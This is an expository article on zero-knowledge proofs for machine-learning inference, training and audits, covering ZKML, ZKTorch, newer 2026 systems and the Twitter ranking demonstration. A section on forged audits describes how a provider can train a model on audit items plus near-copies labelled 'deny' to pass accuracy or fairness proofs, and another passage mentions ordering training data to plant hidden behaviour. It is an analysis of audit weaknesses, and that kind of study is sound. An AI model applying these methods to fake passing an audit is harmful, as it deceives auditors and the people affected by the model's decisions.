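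For example, a circuit with 1 public column, 10 private columns, 5 lookups, copy constraints on all 11 columns and a highest degree of 5 needs $1 + 10 + 15 + 4 = 30$ FFTs of the basic size, 31 FFTs four times as large, and 34 MSMs with KZG. Each additional lookup raises every count by three, even if only one row uses it.

ZKML times each operation once per machine. For each layout, it multiplies these times by the number of times each operation is used, then adds an estimate for building lookup tables and for simple arithmetic. It picks the layout with the lowest total. For a distilled GPT-2 (a smaller version of OpenAI's 2019 language model), choosing a layout this way took 185 seconds. Chen and colleagues estimate that making a proof with every layout would have taken over 12 days. They checked the estimates against real proofs only for the small MNIST network, where the top-ranked layout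 was the fastest and the rank correlation between estimated and real times was 0.89 with KZG.

### Measurements

Chen and colleagues ran ZKML on rented Amazon servers of three sizes, with 32, 64 or 128 virtual processors and 256 GB, 512 GB or 1 TB of memory. These are the results with KZG:

| Model | Parameters | Processors | Proving | Verification | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled GPT-2 | 81.3M | 128 | 3,652 s | 18.70 s | 28.1 kB |
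| Small image generator | 19.5M | 128 | 3,601 s | 93 ms | 28.7 kB |
| Twitter's ranking model | 48.1M | 32 | 359 s | 22 ms | 6.8 kB |
| MobileNet v2, full width | 3.5M | 64 | 1,226 s | 18 ms | 17.7 kB |
| VGG-16 | 15.2M | 32 | 637 s | 10 ms | 12.1 kB |
| ResNet-18 | 0.28M | 32 | 52.9 s | 12 ms | 15.7 kB |
| DLRM (recommendations) | 0.76M | 32 | 34.4 s | 12 ms | 18.8 kB |
| MNIST classifier | 8,100 | 32 | 2.45 s | 7 ms | 6.6 kB |

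The full-width MobileNet would have taken the 2022 system about 80 minutes on twice as many processors. Proving times with IPA are within 13% of these, but verification takes seconds for the larger models.

It is unclear how much text the GPT-2 proof covers. The paper lists 189 million operations for the model, which is consistent with a single token. But *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) gives ZKML's speed as 159 seconds per token, which would imply about 23 tokens. Either way, the server that made the proof could run the model in well under a tenth of a second, so proving took more than 36,000 times as long as running the model.

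GPT-2's verification time also looks wrong. Verification with KZG should take milliseconds for a network of any size, but the paper reports a time longer than the 11.98 seconds with IPA and doesn't explain why. The unit is apparently not a slip for milliseconds, since Chen, Tang and Kang repeat the figure as 19 seconds. One possible cause is the size of the public output, because the verifier has to process every public value and GPT-2 produces a score for each of some 50,000 vocabulary entries.

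More seriously, Chen and colleagues don't say whether the proving times include committing to the weights. The times probably leave this step out. At the 2022 system's estimated hashing rate, hashing the Twitter model's weights alone would take almost 80 minutes on 128 processors, but the whole proof took six minutes on 32. Unless ZKML has a much faster way to commit, which the paper does not describe, proving that an answer came from a particular model would take far longer than the times in the table.

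Chen and colleagues tested the optimizer by comparing its layouts with a fixed grid of 40 columns. Proving took 1.2 to 2.3 times as long with the fixed grid, and VGG-16 slowed the most. When they restricted ZKML to one implementation per layer, proving took 2.5 times as long for MNIST, about 15 times as long for ResNet-18 and 25 times as long for DLRM.

The circuits hardly change accuracy on three small vision models. The MNIST model stays at 99.06%, VGG-16 goes from 90.36% to 90.37%, and ResNet-18 goes from 91.88% to 91.87%. Chen and colleagues give no accuracy for MobileNet, the network on which the 2022 circuits were much less accurate than the ordinary versions.

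The ZKML paper also claims faster proving than zkCNN, but it compares 52.9 seconds for ResNet-18 with zkCNN's 88.3 seconds for VGG-16. ResNet-18 is a much smaller network with slightly higher accuracy (91.9% against 90.3%). On VGG-16, ZKML takes 584 seconds in the comparison table and 637 seconds in the main results, about seven times as long as zkCNN. Comparing networks of similar accuracy makes sense for a provider who can choose one that is easy to prove, but the VGG-16 figures are more relevant to a provider who already has a model to serve. ZKML's proofs are much faster to verify (12 against 59 milliseconds) and much smaller (15 against 341 kB).

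### The zkml library

Kang released the code as zkml in April 2023. The user supplies an input and a trained model in TensorFlow Lite format, and Python scripts convert both. Following the README by Chen and colleagues, the user sets the scale factor and the numbers of rows and columns by hand, although the paper's optimizer can choose the numbers of rows and columns. The suggested settings for MNIST are a scale factor of 512, $2^{17}$ rows and 10 columns. With these settings, the proof takes 4 to 8 seconds and about 2 GB of memory. In Kang's example, the input is a handwritten 5. The circuit gives the digit 5 a score of 6,614, which is 12.9 after dividing by the scale factor, and gives every other digit a negative score.

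The verifier receives four files:

- a configuration file that describes the architecture without the weights
- a verification key for the circuit
- the proof
- the public values, which include the commitment to the model.

The verifier also has to download the public list from the trusted setup. With these, one command checks the proof.

Kang's group published proofs for MNIST, Twitter's ranking model, GPT-2 and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Checking a proof for the Twitter model takes 8.4 milliseconds on a laptop, not counting the time to load the files.

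The library no longer seems to be under active development. SourcePulse's *zkml by ddkang* lists the last commit as about a year old and notes that the README specifies no licence, so it is unclear whether commercial use is allowed. The library's copy of halo2 may lack later security fixes, such as the one for the query collision bug, so it is worth checking for them before using zkml. The episode notes of the Zero Knowledge Podcast introduce ZKTorch as Kang's new project.

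### ZKTorch

ZKTorch replaces the single large grid with small protocols called basic blocks, each of which proves one operation. It commits to every array of numbers in the network with KZG. The 20 basic blocks cover 61 types of layer, compared with ZKML's 43. Some blocks require very little computation. For example, KZG commitments can be added together, so the verifier checks that $f + g = h$ by adding the commitments to $f$ and $g$ and comparing the result with the commitment to $h$. For multiplication by a fixed weight matrix, ZKTorch processes the matrix once in advance, after which the proving time grows only in proportion to the size of the input.

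A large network needs up to 100,000 of these blocks, and sending a separate proof for each would take too much space. ZKTorch therefore merges proofs by accumulation. Suppose two proofs are valid exactly when the quantities $A$ and $A'$ are zero. The prover combines them into $A' + \gamma A$ for a random $\gamma$, which is almost certainly nonzero if either quantity is. Checks that involve products leave extra terms, which the prover must commit to before it learns $\gamma$. An earlier scheme called Mira adds proofs to a running total one at a time. ZKTorch can merge any two totals, so it merges them in pairs, and 1,024 proofs take 10 parallel rounds instead of about a thousand sequential steps. This cut the proving time for GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, from 8,663 to 1,398 seconds. For BERT, a much smaller model, proving became only 1.3 times faster.

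Chen, Tang and Kang measured these times on a server with 64 threads and 4 TB of memory:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Proving | Verification | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110M | 1 | 880 s | 27 s | 4.9 MB |
| GPT-J | 6B | 2 | 1,398 s | 63 s | 6.5 MB |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7B | 1 | 2,646 s | 100 s | 22.9 MB |

On identical hardware, ZKTorch proves GPT-2 in 599 seconds, while ZKML takes 3,601 seconds. But ZKTorch still takes 44 minutes to prove a single token of LLaMA-2-7B, which is far too slow for a chatbot whose answers run to hundreds of tokens. Even verifying the proof takes much longer than running the model for that token. Some vision models take even longer to prove, including a network for analysing 3D medical scans that took six and a half days.

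### Proving costs in 2026

By late 2026 the fastest systems no longer used either halo2 or KZG. *NanoZK* (2026) still uses the halo2 approach and proves a language model layer by layer. It reports about 6.3 seconds for one part of a layer, but its figure of roughly two minutes for a GPT-2-sized model is a projection for 12 graphics processors (GPUs).

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or 23 milliseconds per token. Qwen2.5-32B is an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, more than four times as many as LLaMA-2-7B. The comparison with ZKTorch favors Sable somewhat, because ZKTorch's run covered only one token, so its fixed overhead was not spread over many, and it used CPUs. Much of the difference still comes from the mathematics. Sable uses the sumcheck protocol, which proves a claim about a huge sum by fixing its variables to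 random values one at a time, and so avoids large Fourier transforms. It also works with integers modulo a 31-bit prime, which fit in a single machine word, while halo2's numbers have 254 bits. With such a small prime, ordinary sums could wrap around and let a prover cheat, so Solberg had to prove a bound for every step.

Anthropic's FlashProve goes further by hiding the weights. Solberg reports that it proves inference at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion per token. By default, though, each proof checks only the token that follows a 1,024-token window, and it does not check random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose words.

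| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time compared with ordinary inference | 41–50 times | about 71–93 times |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| Proof size | 135 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Same top choice of token as the 16-bit model | 86.3% | 90.6–93.2% |

The two multiples have different baselines. Solberg compares Sable with his own engine running the same whole-number version of the model. The FlashProve figure, from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), is relative to the time a well-optimised server takes to read a text. Reading takes less time per token than writing, so the multiple should be lower for generated answers.

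Neither system uses elliptic curves, so the warnings of December 2026 do not apply to them. However, their proofs are hundreds or thousands of times larger than ZKML's. Each Sable proof also leaks a little information about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

The new systems commit to the weights once, outside the proof, and reuse the commitment. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers proofs of training, seems to report that committing takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, which is minor for a provider who serves the same model for months.

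At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, compared with about 0.14 cents for the inference itself. Few providers would pay that for every answer, but the spot checks of 2022 now look affordable for language models. If a proof costs 41 to 93 times as much as the inference, proving one answer in a hundred would add 41% to 93% to the computing bill, and one in a thousand would add 4% to 9%.

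## What the proofs can and cannot do for accountability

Kang argues that these proofs let a model provider keep its weights secret and still prove which model it ran. This is true if somebody has tied the commitment $C$ to the advertised model. But a provider can run exactly the model it committed to and still give biased or censored results, as Kang's own example of Twitter illustrates. The proofs therefore do less than Kang promised in the posts that introduced zkml in 2023. He and Gan wanted to confirm that the results of GPT and of Twitter's ranking model are "consistently unbiased and uncensored", and in a later post he looked forward to a future in which "we can fully trust AI systems".

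### The Twitter demonstration

On 31 March 2023 Twitter, now called X, published much of the code behind its "For You" timeline. It withheld the weights of the ranking model to protect users' privacy. On 17 April Kang, Gan, Stoica and Sun showed how Twitter could prove that the model produced its rankings without releasing the weights.

Twitter built the timeline in stages. It computed features from users' likes, retweets and other behaviour, picked a set of candidate tweets and ran the ranking model on each one. The model predicted how likely the user was to like the tweet, reply to it and so on, and a formula combined these probabilities into a score.

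Under the proposal, Twitter publishes a commitment to one version of the ranking model. For a given user and tweet, it then releases the input features, the model's predictions and a proof that the committed model produced those predictions from those features. A user who suspects Twitter is hiding a tweet can request proofs for that tweet and the tweets on the timeline, then compare the scores. If Twitter can't supply a valid proof, the user has reason to think it changed the model.

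The group published three sample proofs but not the weights used in them. Twitter had withheld its production weights, so the group presumably used others. The samples therefore show that inference with this architecture can be proved, but they provide no evidence about a real timeline.

Each proof covers one user and one tweet. Chen and colleagues report 359 seconds per proof for this model on 32 processors, so proving a timeline of 20 tweets would take about two hours. Twenty such servers working in parallel could finish in six minutes at the same total cost. The 359-second figure probably excludes the time needed to commit to the weights.

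Interpreting the result is harder. Suppose the missing tweet scores lower than the tweets on the timeline. The proof covers only the step from features to predictions, so Twitter could have produced the low score by feeding the model false features. Users could check the features that describe their own likes, but not those that summarise other people's behaviour.

Even if the missing tweet scores higher, Twitter may not have censored it. The tweet may never have been picked as a candidate. Twitter also adjusted scores after the model had run. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined the released code for the Knight First Amendment Institute and found that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, so a subscriber's tweet could overtake one that the model had scored higher. Twitter also had classifiers for tweets that break its policies,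 and withheld even the training code for most of them. Platforms increasingly use such classifiers to push borderline posts down silently, a practice known as shadowbanning. A platform can demote a tweet this way without changing the ranking model, and every proof will still be valid.

Kang and his co-authors acknowledge that the other components need checking too, and leave them to other tools, such as vSQL, which proves that answers to database queries are correct. That would trace the features back to a database, but somebody would still have to vouch for the data in it. In June 2023 Kang, Kobi Gurkan and Anna Rose tried one solution for sound recordings. They proposed microphones that sign audio as they capture it, so that a proof can show that a published clip is an honest edit of a signed original. No such microphones existed, so they signed three 30-second clips with Ethereum wallets.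 Twitter's features are harder to secure because they come from Twitter's own records of what users did, and the equivalent would be for every user to sign every like and reply.

Even a fully proved timeline could come from a bad model. If the ranking model has learned to rank one side of an argument low, the proofs of its rankings will still be valid. Narayanan points out that a model's behaviour depends much more on its training data than on its code, so an auditor would also want to know about the data.

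### Proofs about training data

Two years after the first ImageNet proofs, Kang's group extended the method to training. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) describe a protocol called ZkAudit:

1. The provider publishes a hash of every training example.
2. Public random numbers fix the order in which training uses the examples. Otherwise the provider could choose an order that plants hidden behaviour in the model.
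3. Starting from random weights or a public pretrained model, the provider trains the network and proves that it computed every update of the weights correctly.
4. The provider publishes a commitment to the final weights.

Anyone can then propose an audit, which is a function $F$ of the data and the weights. The provider publishes the result with a proof and keeps both inputs secret.

Training needs more precise arithmetic than inference. Each step changes the weights by a small amount, often a hundredth of the computed correction or less, and the 2022 circuits would distort these changes because they always rounded down. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues round to the nearest number instead. Rounding down also seems to explain most of the accuracy gap in the 2022 system. With the new rounding, the three MobileNets come within 0.1 points of the accuracy of TensorFlow's ordinary versions.

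Proving one training step on one image takes between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds for the full-width MobileNet, depending on the precision. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues fine-tuned MobileNets on photographs of skin diseases, flowers and cars, and their accuracy came within 0.7 points of ordinary training. The cheapest run that came within one point would cost $282 to prove. They estimated such costs from single steps and did not prove a whole training run.

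| Audit | Data | What the provider proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Film ratings | Where an item ranks among the others, within 5% or 1% | $0.42 or $10.59 |
| Counterfactual | Film ratings | How recommendations change after training on altered inputs | $8,456 |
| Copyright | Flower photographs | That no training image resembles the claimant's image | $108 |
| Demographic disparity | Flower photographs | Summary statistics for each group | $108 |

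The last row tests only cost, since flowers have no demographic groups. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also note that the counterfactual audit costs 0.07% of the $13 million average for a financial audit of an S&P 500 company. The comparison means little, since their recommender has only about a million parameters and covers 3,706 films.

The copyright audit can miss images the model was trained on, because the proof of training rules out undeclared data only from the starting point onwards. Fine-tuning usually starts from a public pretrained model, and the audit would not detect a photographer's pictures in that model's pretraining data. The result also depends on how similar two images must be to count as a match.

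### Passing an audit with forged data

A provider can also make its commitment more informative by proving how well the committed model performs. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) combine proofs of a model's benchmark answers with a hash of its weights. As in the 2022 spot checks, a customer can later challenge an answer, and the provider must then prove that the answer came from weights with the same hash.

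The provider also decides how much of the benchmark to reveal. If it publishes every answer, outsiders can look for problems nobody planned to test for, such as a face recogniser working better on white men. Publishing only the total score protects the model from copying but hides such problems.

A more serious weakness arises when the provider knows the test questions in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor requires the model to be 95% accurate, but the insurer would rather deny nearly everything.

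The insurer puts the audit claims into its training data with the correct answers. Around each one it adds near-copies marked "deny". For a valid $3,000 claim from a 40-year-old, it adds claims from slightly older and younger people, and claims for slightly more and less money. It then trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, until the tree fits all of this data. The tree gives the right answer on every audit claim and denies any claim that isn't almost identical to one of them. A proof of accuracy passes, and so does a proof of training, because the insurer did train the model correctly on this data.

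Luck and colleagues tested a variant of the attack on six public datasets, with audit sets of 500 or 1,000 records. In one case the model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. Similar attacks made unfair models look fair. Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't reliably expose the forgery, because the attacker can add copies of the audit records until standard statistical tests find no difference. Most of the evidence comes from decision trees, with only preliminary experiments on neural networks. But it is also easy to inflate a neural network's score by training it on the test answers, so the weakness is unlikely to be limited to trees.

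The study also examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable as designed. The other three, including zkCNN, are vulnerable if the audit uses a public dataset, as their authors suggest it could. The same objection applies to South and colleagues' scheme, which is not among the nine, because they demonstrate it on public benchmarks.

The 2022 accuracy protocol resists the attack because the provider commits to its model before seeing the customer's test set. It needs only one audit, whereas the two other schemes that resist the attack rely on checks during deployment. In their appendix on the 2022 paper, Luck and colleagues write that it "gets the core design right". Their remaining reservation is that it does not formally guarantee accuracy on data outside the test set.

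They derive such a guarantee for their own protocol. Suppose the auditor draws $n$ fresh examples at random after the provider has committed, and accepts the model if its error rate on them is at most $t + \delta$. A model whose true error rate is above $t + 2\delta$ then passes with a probability of at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.02$, this is less than 0.001. The 2022 paper bases its sample sizes on the same inequality, so it already comes close to providing a guarantee of this kind. The main extra condition is that the customer must draw the test examples at random from the kind of inputs it will later send.

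Fresh test data is a recurring expense because once the provider has seen a test set, the customer can't safely reuse it for the next version of the model. A provider that retrains every month needs a new commitment each time, and its customers need newly labelled examples.

ZkAudit also has the provider commit before an audit begins, so a test on fresh data would expose a forged model. But its copyright and demographic audits examine data that the provider chose, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol does not protect against manipulated training data.

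### What the customer still has to trust

All of these guarantees assume that the circuit matches the model, and ZKML has no formal proof that it does. Under-constrained circuits accept false results, as the flawed Zcash circuit did. *Towards Fuzzing Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits* (2025) also describes over-constrained circuits, which reject some correct results. Under the 2022 escrow protocol, an honest provider with an over-constrained circuit could lose its deposit. Software that generates circuits automatically, as ZKML does, can introduce either fault.

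Pressure to make proofs faster adds to the risk. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) explains that compilers repeat the same gadgets hundreds of times across a network's layers, which leaves many redundant checks. Removing them saves work, but if a developer removes a necessary check by mistake, the verifier may accept a forged proof.

Customers therefore depend on experts to review the code. Kang, Gurkan and Rose warned that nobody had audited the code for their audio demonstration and that it was unfit for production. South and colleagues used a rival library, EZKL. Its developer, Zkonduit, states that the security firm Trail of Bits audited version 21.0.0. That audit can't cover later changes to the code, and each new model still needs a correct translation into a circuit.

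ZKML also makes the model's architecture public. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a significant constraint for many applications, since many companies now build on open models such as Llama. It is a bigger obstacle for the providers Kang most wants to hold to account, such as OpenAI, which kept GPT-4's architecture secret along with its weights.

### Trusted hardware and re-running

Customers could also get similar assurance from trusted hardware or an independent auditor. Trusted hardware is a chip that runs the model in a protected area of memory and signs a statement of which program and weights it loaded. An auditor would receive the weights in confidence and re-run the model to check a sample of the provider's answers.

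| Method | Computing for one checked answer | Who sees the weights | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 71–93 times ordinary inference with FlashProve | The provider | Whoever wrote and reviewed the circuit and proof software |
| Trusted hardware | Slightly more than ordinary inference | The provider | The chip's manufacturer and its protection against tampering |
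| Re-running | One extra inference | The provider and the auditor | The auditor |

Trusted hardware adds little enough overhead to be used for every answer. But the provider, who has the most to gain from tampering, may have the chip in its own data centre. Researchers have extracted signing keys from Intel's processors more than once, and anyone with such a key can sign false statements. Kang's proposed microphones would depend on the same kind of protected key.

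An auditor who re-runs the model needs the provider's settings and random seeds, and must allow for small rounding differences between chips. The main objection to re-running, though, is about trust. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues argue that an auditor needs rare expertise, strong security and access to trade secrets, and that often no auditor is acceptable to both sides. Audits that rely on the developer's own documents are weaker still, because the developer can report selectively, as Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*.

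For an ordinary commercial chatbot, an auditor who re-runs a sample would probably give customers enough assurance for far less money. The auditor could also inspect the filters and databases that a proof of inference leaves out. The extra cost of proofs is easier to justify between parties who would never accept the same auditor, such as rival companies or governments.

### Adoption

Kang and his co-authors do not report that any model provider has adopted their proofs. The 2023 post describes what users could do "if Twitter incorporated zkml proofs into their product", and a year later Chen and colleagues wrote that much work remained before widespread deployment. In 2025 Scaramuzza and colleagues wrote that systems that verify the whole process, from raw data to finished output, were largely conceptual.

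Speed was the obvious obstacle at the time, and the systems of 2026 have done much to remove it, but providers still have little reason to volunteer proofs. A provider that publishes a commitment to its model gives customers a way to catch it swapping models, and gains little in return unless customers or regulators demand proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that a provider may refuse an audit that would reveal too much, and their protocol cannot force the provider to comply.
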